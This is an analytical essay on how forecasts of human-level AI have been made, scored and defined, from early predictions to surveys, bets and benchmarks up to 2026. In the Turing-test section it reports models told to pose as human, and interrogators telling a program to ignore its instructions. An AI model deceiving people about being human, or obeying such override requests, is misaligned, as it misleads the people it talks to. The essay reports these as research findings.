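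The failed forecasts come from an earlier period, but there are only fifteen of them, and they could hardly have included long-range ones, because a forecast made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if its deadline was less than 42 years away. The collection also leaves out many early pessimists. It contains no forecast from before the 1990s that was for more than fifty years ahead. Armstrong attributes this to doubters at the time, who tended to call AI impossible and so gave no date to plot.

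Armstrong and Sotala's better argument doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Research on expert judgement shows that experts do well at tasks where they quickly learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but nobody predicting human-level AI in 1970 had been able to learn by comparing earlier predictions with its actual arrival. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who confidently gives a date, whether or not forecasters tend to say it is twenty years away.

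### The same forecasts, read differently

AI Impacts (2015) reviewed the collection and cut it from 95 forecasts to about 65. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, it removed survey results, duplicates, forecasts that one person had repeated within ten years, and some entries that did not seem to be about general AI. It also added a few forecasts that the original search had missed.

They then replaced Armstrong's single date with two others. The first is the earliest year by which a forecast implies that human-level AI is more likely than not to exist. The second is the latest year by which it implies that human-level AI is less likely than not to exist. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. "I disagree that we will have human-level AI in 2050" gives only the second date, 2050, although the speaker may be just as doubtful about 2065.

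Neither date is necessarily the year by which the forecaster thinks AI has a 50% chance of existing. Someone who expects AI by 2020, but is asked only whether it will exist in 2060, will say yes and be recorded as predicting 2060. The first kind of date can therefore be much too late, and the second much too early.

| | Armstrong's dates, original collection | Armstrong's dates, edited collection | Earliest year AI is more likely than not | Latest year AI is less likely than not |
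|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2030 | 2030 | 2037 | 2033 |
| Mean | 2040 | 2046 | 2067 | 2067 |

Editing the collection moved the mean by six years and left the median unchanged. Reading the statements differently moved the mean by another twenty-one years. AI Impacts considers the means fairly meaningless because a few extreme forecasts dominate them. In a collection of sixty forecasts, changing one entry from 2500 to 3000 moves the mean by about eight years and doesn't affect the median. AI Impacts gives the example of someone who says AI will obviously exist before 3000 AD. Its method would record that forecast as 3000.

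The medians are much more stable, differing by at most seven years, so the typical date does not depend heavily on how one reads phrases like "by" and "within". The forecasters may still have been predicting different events. Both methods treat a forecast about replacing scientists as a date for human-level AI, so their dates can match even if both misclassify the event.

A median for the whole collection also mixes forecasts from very different times. The median year by which AI is more likely than not is 2024 for forecasts made before 2000 and 2042 for later ones. The two groups are similar, though, in how many years ahead the forecasters expected AI. The six forecasts from before 1980 are an exception, because all of them put AI less than thirty years away, and thirty years is the median for the collection. If each forecast had an even chance of being below thirty years, the chance of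 all six being below it would be only 1 in 64.

AI Impacts gives an example of how the choice of method can create an apparent disagreement. Suppose that in 2000 one person said AI would come "in about 100 years" and another said "within about 100 years". Armstrong's rules date the first forecast to 2100. If we treat the second as a range and take its midpoint, we get 2050. The two dates are fifty years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

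Under AI Impacts' method, both statements count as predictions that AI is more likely than not by 2100, so the disagreement disappears. But the second speaker may have thought that AI would probably come around 2030 and chose a century to be safe. In that case the two speakers disagree by seventy years, and no rule could detect it, because the second speaker didn't write down the earlier date. The second speaker also never said when AI was unlikely, so that statement isn't included in the median of 2033.

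### The expert column that wasn't

Armstrong and Sotala had also concluded that experts' forecasts looked just like non-experts'. They repeated this in 2014 with their colleague ÓhÉigeartaigh, giving a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Grace (2016) reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the comparison was based on a misreading of the spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

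The public data had no column separating experts from non-experts. Several columns recorded how people had arrived at their forecasts, and one of these, labelled "expert authority", seems to have marked forecasts that relied on an expert's unexplained judgement. The label applied to 62 forecasts and not to the other 33, the same numbers as the "experts" and "non-experts" in the paper.

An AI researcher who gave a detailed argument could therefore count as a non-expert, while a journalist who trusted an AI researcher could count as an expert. The non-experts included Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both work on general AI, and the experts included Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article that quoted Minsky. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were in both groups, because each had made several forecasts and had not always explained them.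 Grace remarks that this overlap makes it less surprising that the two groups made similar forecasts.

She estimated that only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, though another thirty or so were doubtful for other reasons. The original comparison suggests that forecasts based on authority are much like other forecasts, but this is not very interesting, because whether Kurzweil mentions computer hardware on a particular occasion makes little difference to the date he predicts.

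Grace did not have time to classify everyone properly as an expert or non-expert. The nearest substitute is AI Impacts' division of forecasters by field, which treats AGI researchers separately from other AI researchers. These are its figures for forecasts made since 2000:

| Group | Number of people | Median year by which AI is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
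| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The groups no longer look the same. AI researchers who worked on AGI expected human-level AI eighteen years earlier than other AI researchers did. They may have known something their colleagues did not, but people who think general AI is close are also more likely to choose to work on it. The futurists and the others numbered only six each, so adding one or two people could change either group's median by decades. The order was different before 2000, when the median was 1988 for seven AI researchers and 2031 for eight futurists. That gap arose at least partly because many of the AI researchers had made their forecasts much earlier.

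Armstrong counted the forecasts again for the same four groups. The share that placed AI 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% for AGI researchers, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. These percentages would fit groups of 13, 15, 22 and 8 people, so the 13% may represent a single forecast. He still saw a tendency to favour this period in every group except "others". But this range is wider than the original one, so it would include more forecasts even without such a tendency.

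The correction therefore removes the evidence that experts and non-experts make the same forecasts, but it does not show that experts make better ones, since two groups can give different dates and both be wrong. The mislabelled column does not affect the wide spread of dates, the lack of support for the Maes-Garreau law or the argument about feedback. AI Impacts also found almost no correlation between people's ages and how far away they thought AI was. It estimated that public statements were about a decade more optimistic than survey answers from similar people.

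### Grading Kurzweil

Almost none of the collected forecasts could be shown to be right, because human-level AI had not arrived. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) could be tested differently because it described the world of 2009 in detail. After 2009, Armstrong asked for volunteers to judge that description.

According to *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, Armstrong divided the text into 172 statements. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did, making 531 judgements on a five-point scale from true to false. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order. Armstrong allowed Kurzweil two extra years, so a statement that became true by 2011 counted. He told the volunteers to decide what words such as "many", "most" and "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999, and not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt.

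A second group, working through the volunteering website Youtopia, judged the same statements except for one left out by accident. These volunteers could choose which statements to judge, so their results are less reliable.

Kurzweil had already graded his own predictions twice. The science journalist John Rennie quotes the first attempt, from January 2010, in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum). The second is in Kurzweil's *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). The volunteers' totals below come from *Assessing Kurzweil*.

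| Judge | Predictions counted | Correct or nearly correct | Wrong or nearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 30% | 57% |

Kurzweil rated the remaining predictions partly correct, while the volunteers found them impossible to decide. The judges also disagreed on how many predictions the book contains. *The New Atlantis* reports that another judge, Alex Knapp of *Forbes*, found most of the predictions for 2009 wrong.

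Two simple explanations account for only a little of the gap between Kurzweil and the nine volunteers. In October he counted 12 predictions as "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true soon, but without them his score is still 78%. He also divided the text into 25 fewer predictions than the volunteers did, but even if all 25 extra statements were false, his 127 successes would still be 74% of the total. Most of the gap must come from how the judges understood the words or the facts.

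Kurzweil's explanations show how loosely his predictions could be read. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore music players on their sleeves, and he illustrated it with a jacket that had eighteen pockets for gadgets. A reader in 1999 would probably have imagined a computer built into the jacket.

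Kurzweil also marked as correct his prediction that most portable computers would not have keyboards. He counted music players, cameras and phones as portable computers, and argued that the rest of the passage in his book supported this reading. One commenter on the volunteers' results objected that notebook computers still had keyboards and that people did not typically replace them with phones. The two could agree about every device on sale and still judge the prediction differently, because they meant different things by "portable computer".

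The word "common" caused a similar dispute. Kurzweil insisted that three-dimensional chips were "commonly used" in 2009. IEEE Spectrum called them a niche product and cited a market forecast that by 2015 they would make up about 25% of the memory market and only about 6% of the rest. Kurzweil's reading seems hard to defend, but predicting a specific market share would have avoided the argument.

Splitting a passage into statements can also change the score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half the marks for the passage even though its only surprising claim had failed.

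The judges disagreed for reasons besides vague wording. Kurzweil had a reputation to protect, while the volunteers had instructions to be strict. Some volunteers may not have known about the latest devices, and Kurzweil may have overestimated how many people used them. The totals don't show how much each reason contributed. Armstrong and colleagues considered 42% impressive for such specific predictions, but nobody had asked other forecasters to describe 2009, so there was no score to compare it with.

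Loose wording can also make a forecast look worse. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed a summer study at Dartmouth College on machines that use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues judged the proposal very wrong, because all of these tasks had proved much harder than its organisers claimed and remained unfinished in 2014. Yet the organisers had written only that they thought "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems". One good result in one area might be enough to make that literally true.

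Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019, from the same book, did worse. For *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), Armstrong divided them into 105 statements, and volunteers judged more than half strongly wrong.

Precise wording narrows arguments about forecasts, even when it doesn't end them. Kurzweil had predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. In 2010 he defended this by pointing out that IBM was building such a machine and planned to start it in 2012. The meaning of "20 quadrillion" was clear, so he and his critics disagreed only about whether a forecast that is three years late should count as correct.

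Kurzweil argued that if a computer passed the Turing test in 2033 instead of 2029, his vision would still be "essentially correct", because his critics expected it to happen centuries later or never. This is a fair comparison between him and those critics. But he did not say how late a forecast could be and still count as correct, so a judge can't use his rule to decide whether 2040 would also count.

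## Milestones written so that they can be checked, 2002 to 2026

Kurzweil's books left most of the Turing test undefined, but he had to write rules for it when he bet that a computer would pass by 2029. Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, took the other side in 2002. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), $20,000 is at stake. Wired's *Wanna Bet?* described predictions as "usually just cheap talk, rarely revisited", and Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly started a project called Long Bets to make forecasters accountable. Kurzweil and Kapor's wager was the project's first.

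### Twenty-four hours of conversation

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the general rules. A committee of three runs the test: Kurzweil, Kapor and a third person whom they choose together, or substitutes for them. The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils" who are strangers to the judges. The test then goes as follows:

1. Each judge exchanges text messages with the computer for two hours and with each of the three foils for two hours, so the interviews take 24 hours in all.
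2. The computer and the foils all try to seem human, and all of them may invent a life story.
3. Each judge labels every candidate as human or machine. The computer has to fool at least two of the three judges.
4. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank has to be at least as high as that of two of the foils.

If a computer meets both conditions before the end of 2029, Kurzweil wins. The human foils may not have brain implants or help from a computer, and the computer may not contain living neurons. These restrictions make sense because Kurzweil expected people and machines to merge.

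The rules fix several weaknesses in Turing's own forecast, which allowed only five minutes with an "average" interrogator. In two hours, a judge can teach a candidate a card game or return to a story it told an hour earlier. The ranking also prevents a program from winning just because the judges call everybody human.

A computer could fail even if the judges can't tell it from the people. If each judge picks one candidate at random as the machine, the computer fools at least two judges in about 84% of trials, and it still has to do well enough in the ranking. The general rules require at least three trials per session but don't specify how many the computer must pass. A program with a 30% chance of passing each of three trials has a 66% chance of passing at least one and a 3% chance of passing all three. The committee can set the required number in its detailed rules, preferably before anyone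 knows the scores.

A claimed pass in 2014 did not settle the bet. The organisers of an event in London announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test by convincing a third of the judges that it was human in five-minute chats. Kurzweil stood to gain from a pass, but he found the program lacking and posted a transcript to show why. He expects a long period of dubious claims before a computer really passes.

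Small differences in the rules may also change the forecast. In September 2025, on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor* (2020) showed an 85% chance that Kurzweil would win. For a separate but similar-sounding "long, informed, adversarial Turing test", the site's median date was April 2029, which implies a slightly better than even chance by the end of that year. Different numbers of people answered the two questions (524 and 174), so the gap may reflect differences between the forecasters as well as between the rules.

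### Counting jobs

Nils Nilsson meant his employment test to replace the Turing test. In a 2005 article that the Foresight Institute quotes, he proposed measuring progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can "acceptably" perform. He took examples from America's Job Bank, a list of job classifications, such as financial examiner, paralegal, marriage counsellor, dishwasher, roofer's helper and hand packer. He expected some colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs, and replied that human-level AI means being able to do them.

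Nilsson's test produces a score, so it can measure progress long before any system gets full marks. It also shows how much that score depends on having a body. By a rough count, eight of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's sample are mainly manual, so a program without a robot could score at most 14 out of 22, or 64%.

The score depends on how one weights occupations, though. The occupation of geographer counts as much as that of retail salesperson, although the United States has millions of salespeople and only a couple of thousand geographers. Somebody also has to decide whether a machine's work is acceptable in jobs such as marriage counselling.

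Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, also looked for alternatives to Turing's test. He noted that critics who called it too behavioural or too dependent on language were, paradoxically, asking for even broader and harder tests. He was interested in tests that help researchers make progress. A test for that purpose should be within reach and show what to fix next, whereas a forecaster can use one that every existing machine fails completely.

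*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports a measurement much like Nilsson's, but of tasks instead of jobs. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of how AI models performed over 6,000 text-based tasks derived from a US government catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the researchers expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030.

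Using people from the trade as judges is a fairly good way to decide what is acceptable. But a result of 97% on this measure would not be equivalent to 97% on Nilsson's, because the researchers chose tasks that a language model could attempt, which excludes work such as washing dishes and mending roofs. The projection is also for "minimally sufficient quality", which is a lower standard than doing the work as well as a typical employee.

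### Four milestones in no agreed order

Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, avoided choosing one definition by asking about four milestones. They asked 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in March 2009, when AI would pass the Turing test, solve problems as well as a third-grade pupil (about nine years old), do Nobel-quality science, and go beyond the human level.

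Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report that these respondents saw a 50% chance of success by 2030 for the third-grade milestone, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality work. A survey with a single question about "human-level AI" could have produced any of these dates, depending on which milestone respondents had in mind.

The respondents did not agree that AI would reach the milestones in the order child, adult, genius. They agreed only that superhuman AI would not come before the other three. One thought Nobel-quality work would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine good enough to pass the test would have to hide its mental superiority. Another pointed out that a program might pass a third-grade exam through better language processing "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child". In that case,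 passing the exam would be poor evidence that the other milestones were near.

Separate milestones therefore preserve information that a single question loses, but they don't show which one matters. The sample was also tiny, and nearly all respondents worked on AI. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that the researchers asked how $100 billion a year in funding would change the dates, but a typo changed the figure to $1 billion for some respondents. The answers moved by only a few years either way.

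### Most professions, or every task

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They thought "human-level intelligence" was an elusive notion that would put some people off, so they defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most", which could mean most entries on a list of professions or the professions that most working people have. The definition also doesn't specify whether a machine pilot would have to match a typical person or a typical pilot.

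Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied. Their median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, with 2022 for a 10% chance and 2075 for 90%. The mean for a 50% chance was 2081, because people could choose any year up to 5000 and a few chose very late ones. These figures exclude anyone who answered "never", as 16.5% did for the 90% date. Three of the four groups had medians between 2048 and 2050 for a 50% chance. The overall median was earlier largely because of the biggest group, 72 people who had attended conferences on AGI.

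AI Impacts uses a much more demanding definition of HLMI in its surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on 2,778 researchers who replied in October 2023. Under its definition, HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes from simply being human, such as eligibility for jury service, and to think about what is feasible rather than what people adopt.

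This wording removes the doubt about "most" and settles the question of cost, but "every" means that a single task can hold up the whole milestone. If machines could do everything better and more cheaply than people except tune church organs, they would not yet count as HLMI in this sense, though they would have met Müller and Bostrom's definition long before.

The two surveys nevertheless gave similar dates, 2040 and 2047. The wording may still have affected the answers, because different people responded, ten years apart, and the progress of AI in between could have offset the effect of the stricter definition.

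### Sixty-nine years between two questions

Grace and colleagues also asked some of their respondents about the "full automation of labor". Labour is fully automatable when, for every occupation, unaided machines can do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. The question repeated the instructions about juries and feasibility. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but a 50% chance of full automation only by 2116, although machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

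Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. But the researchers assigned the questions at random, which means the two groups should have held much the same views.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers calculated the two dates. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Instead of taking medians of these answers, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead, up to 50 years for full automation. If they still thought full automation was unlikely by then, their answers didn't include a date when it would become likely, so that date came only from the fitted curve.

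Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at the answers before any curve-fitting. Among respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for full automation. So the gap is real, though its exact size is uncertain. He also found that views about full automation were polarised. For 2080 and 2100, large groups of respondents gave probabilities near zero or near 100%, and few gave one close to the average.

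One proposed explanation is that people were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption" only in the HLMI question, so those answering the other questions may have allowed for wars and disasters. The median chance of HLMI within 40 years was 50%, and the median chance of full automation within 50 years was 10%. If the two questions describe the same event and differ only in that assumption, a typical respondent must have thought a disruption at least 80% likely. That is hard to believe, because the median chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad was 5% or 10% in the same survey, depending on the question, and lesser disasters would have to account for the rest.

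People may also think of tasks as mental and of occupations as partly physical. This probably explains some of the gap, since many jobs involve manual work. But the respondents also gave a later date for automating AI researchers, who work mostly at a desk, than for HLMI.

Respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a world in which nobody has a job, which would take longer than inventing the machines. But the same instruction applied to individual occupations, and respondents expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers and shop assistants well before 2050. For this explanation to hold, they must have ignored the instruction mainly on the last question.

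The most convincing explanation is that people's dates depended on what they had just been thinking about. Those who dated full automation had first considered truck drivers, shop assistants, surgeons and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. The survey's separate tasks were mostly short and well defined, such as folding laundry or transcribing speech, and respondents expected all but six of the 39 to be feasible within ten years. People who have just thought about the jobs hardest to automate will probably give later dates than people who have thought about tasks like these.

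Smaller changes in wording also had large effects in the same survey. People asked to name the year when HLMI would reach a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while people asked for the probability of HLMI by a given year put it 34 years away. The researchers could test the explanation directly by asking half of the next sample about occupations before HLMI.

Adamczewski recommends pooling the answers to the two questions, which gives a 50% date of 2073. He worries that readers otherwise pick the number they prefer, and he has some evidence for this, since six of the seven articles that cited either result gave only the HLMI date and the other gave both. A single figure would prevent this. But if the two groups understood their questions to be about different events, 2073 is an average that doesn't forecast either event, so it seems better to report both dates together.

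### The surveys of 2024 to 2026

AI Impacts published a fourth round in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), the researchers collected the answers in December 2024 and still could not explain the gap.

| Year of survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
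| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

In eight years, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) went from 45 years away to 18. Both dates have become earlier since 2022, and the gap between them has nearly halved. The wording stayed the same, which suggests that researchers have changed their minds.

The researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. They think staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey uses to find participants. The answers were also more than eighteen months old when they appeared, a long time in this field.

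A different sample of forecasters can move the date further than a year of progress does. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that half of a set of volunteer forecasters, most with at most a few years' experience in AI, expected HLMI by 2030. It uses AI Impacts' wording for HLMI and adds that this seemingly includes robotics. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also reports a median of 2030, apparently from the same exercise, but describes HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Only Epoch AI's description would therefore seem to include physical work such as plumbing.

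Some researchers think the milestone has already been reached under a looser definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll by Cybernews, which defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of 103 researchers, a small sample, 22.3% said AGI already exists. Someone could hold this view and still expect HLMI in 2042 without contradiction, because the definitions differ.

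The Forecasting Research Institute used a stricter standard in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). To count as AGI, AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Leaving out manual work makes this standard easier to meet than HLMI in one respect, but it compares AI with much more capable people than the typical human used in 2012. The median date was 2050 for the institute's expert panel and 2047 for its superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

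Those dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%) and would expect it to reach 50% some years later. A headline saying that experts expect AGI in 2050 would therefore overstate their confidence. It would also be unfair to conclude from AI Impacts' earlier date of 2042 that the panel is more sceptical, because AI Impacts fitted its curves on the assumption that HLMI will arrive eventually.

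### The slowest criterion

Two long-running Metaculus questions each list four feats that one unified system must be able to perform, in an attempt to avoid a general description of AGI. "Unified" means, for instance, that the system can explain its answer to a mathematics problem or report on its progress in a video game.

| Type of ability | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and sound |
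| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Average 90% on the MMLU exam, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Problem solving | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, having trained on fewer than ten SAT papers | Solve 90% of interview-level problems in the APPS programming set at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

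The Loebner Prize was an annual Turing-test contest. Winograd schemas are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that people resolve using common sense. The SAT is an American university entrance test, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and *Montezuma's Revenge* is a video game from 1984. On 26 July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 23 August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for general AI. According to Grace and colleagues, the site's median for AGI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025.

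Each feat is fairly easy to check, but the question stays open until a single system has performed all four. Suppose AI systems could converse, resolve pronouns and do the mathematics by 2024, but nobody tried a unified system on *Montezuma's Revenge* until 2028. The official date for weakly general AI would then be 2028. A forecaster who says 2028 may be predicting when a laboratory will test a system on the game, which is a poor guide to when machines will become more capable.

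Some of the criteria are hard to apply for other reasons. The Loebner contest has not taken place since 2019. A similar test would do, but someone would have to run it with a system whose developers allow it to pretend to be human. The limit on SAT papers was a sensible safeguard against memorised answers, but developers now train their models on enormous collections of web text, and few could show that these contain fewer than ten SAT papers, so a model might prove new theorems and still not meet a criterion about school mathematics.

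Errors in MMLU's answer key could make a general AI fail the test. If 30% of the key's answers for one subject were wrong, a system that answered every question correctly would score only 70% in that subject and miss the 75% minimum, while a weaker system that had memorised the key would pass.

If Metaculus dropped a criterion once everyone agreed that AI had met it in spirit, forecasters who had read the rules closely and predicted a late date because of the video game would have a legitimate complaint. Nobody would then know in advance which of the remaining criteria would count.

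### Tests and judges

The milestones use awkward criteria because somebody would have to interpret a broader description. If a milestone is defined by a measurement, a machine might pass without having the ability the measurement was meant to test. If it describes the ability itself, a judge has to decide whether the machine has it, and the judge may be slow, biased or open to persuasion.

An AI's earnings are easy to check. In September 2025, Metaculus showed a 12% chance that before 2030 an AI told to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000, would succeed. But a mediocre system might reach that target through one lucky product, especially if thousands of people tried.

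A list of harder tasks leaves less to luck, but a referee still has to interpret the terms. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) describe a bet that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI forecasts, offered to Elon Musk. One task was to convert arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can verify. Another was to write a computer program, and gluing together code from existing libraries would not count. That exclusion blocks an obvious shortcut, but human programmers use libraries all the time, so a referee would have to decide how much library code to allow. Supporters raised the stake to $500,000 and Kelly offered to host the bet alongside Kapor and Kurzweil's, but Musk did not respond.

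Some proposals rely on existing judges. MIRI quotes Ben Goertzel's "robot college student test", which a robot passes by enrolling at a university, taking classes in the same way as people do and getting a degree. Examiners have long experience of deciding who deserves a degree, and no stake in forecasts about AI. But they design their exams for humans, and a machine may be able to recite a textbook without understanding any of it, which is unusual for a student.

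The Forecasting Research Institute's 80% is the chance that most of its panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, so it openly relies on judges. Panellists can disregard a faulty answer key or a discontinued prize, but they can also be swayed by fashion, and forecasters have to predict what the panel will think as well as what AI will do. The two are easy to confuse. For an earlier report, the institute asked experts what share of the panel would choose each of several descriptions of AI in 2030, then presented the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. It corrected the wording in late 2025 after critics objected.

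Kapor and Kurzweil's rules fix the hours, the number of judges and the pass marks, but allow changes if a rule turns out to be inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intention. While both men are available, they must agree on any change. Agreement was probably easier in 2002, when neither knew which changes would help him, than it will be by 2029, when both will know.

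## The early definitions applied to the AI systems of 2025 and 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can work directly inside other software instead of only recommending what a person should do next. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The term AGI is newer than most of the terms in the early forecasts, but the same systems can be checked against the older definitions. In this table, "undecidable" means that a definition's wording does not settle whether the systems meet it, however much we learn about the machines.

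| Early definition | Verdict in October 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turing: interrogators are right no more than 70% of the time | Met, but long after 2000 | Language models did it in 2025 |
| Ulam: an "essential singularity" in history | Undecidable | He gave no date, rate or sign |
| Good: a machine far better than anyone at every intellectual activity | Not met | One weak field is enough to fail |
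| Good: an intelligence explosion | Probably not met | AI speeds up AI research, but apparently not by enough |
| Simon: any work a man can do | Not met | It includes manual trades |
| Minsky, as *Life* quoted him: the general intelligence of an average person | Not met | His examples include greasing a car and having a fight |
| Moravec and Bostrom: the brain's computing power | Met | Supercomputers had passed both figures by 2018 |
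| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence | Undecidable | He did not say at how many things |
| Vinge, 2007: superior "in every intellectual and creative dimension" | Not met | One weak field is enough to fail |
| Bostrom: much smarter than the best brains in practically every field | Not met | Current systems still fail at too much |
| Extropians: the moment of fastest progress | Undecidable | Nobody can tell until progress slows |
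| Kurzweil: change "so rapid" that it transforms human life | Undecidable | He set no speed |

### Turing's game, played 1,023 times

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran an experiment close to the one Turing described. They recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to choose which was the person.

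The researchers told all the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human. They also gave some of the models the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and rarely writes more than five words at a time. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

| Program | How often interrogators chose it as the human | Turing's forecast (at least 30%) | As convincing as a person (about 50%) |
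|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 with the persona | 56% | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 without it | 38% | Yes | Not reliably |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% | Yes | Not reliably |
| ELIZA | 23% | No | No |
| GPT-4o without it | 21% | No | No |

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be human more often than they did the real people it played against. Without the persona, the model meets Turing's forecast but not the stricter standard of being as convincing as a person.

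The results also show how low Turing's pass mark of 30% was. Among the Prolific participants, ELIZA fooled interrogators in 27% of its games. Some judged it human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. An interrogator guessing at random would be wrong half the time, so a program could reach 30% even if interrogators did noticeably better than chance.

Turing was wrong about the date, and he also greatly underestimated how much storage the computer would need. He expected a machine with about 125 megabytes to succeed. The version of Llama in the experiment has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up more than 3,000 times as much space even at one byte each.

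The conversations were fairly shallow. Half the games had no more than eight messages, and interrogators made small talk in 61% of games but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they said something bizarre or told the program to ignore its instructions. The models were also instructed, as part of their persona, not to show wide knowledge. One expert surveyed in 2009 had similarly predicted that a machine would have to hide its superiority. An experienced judge with two hours, as in Kurzweil and Kapor's bet, would be much harder to fool.

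### Any work a man can do

Simon's forecast fails if there is even one trade that machines can't practise. OpenAI says Astra can lay out a printed circuit board, animate a car's transmission and draft a tax return from a wage statement. In a demonstration video, it formatted a legal contract and built a game while booking a tennis court. Astra does all of this on a computer, but Simon's "any work" also includes physical jobs such as rewiring a house.

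Astra's desk work is harder to judge, because the company that sells it chose the examples. Axios cautions that nobody yet knows how well it does such work in the real world without critical errors. In an independent study, Mertens and colleagues found that by late 2025 models did over 70% of text-based tasks of about an hour and a half to a minimally sufficient standard. That is impressive, but far short of doing all work, even all desk work.

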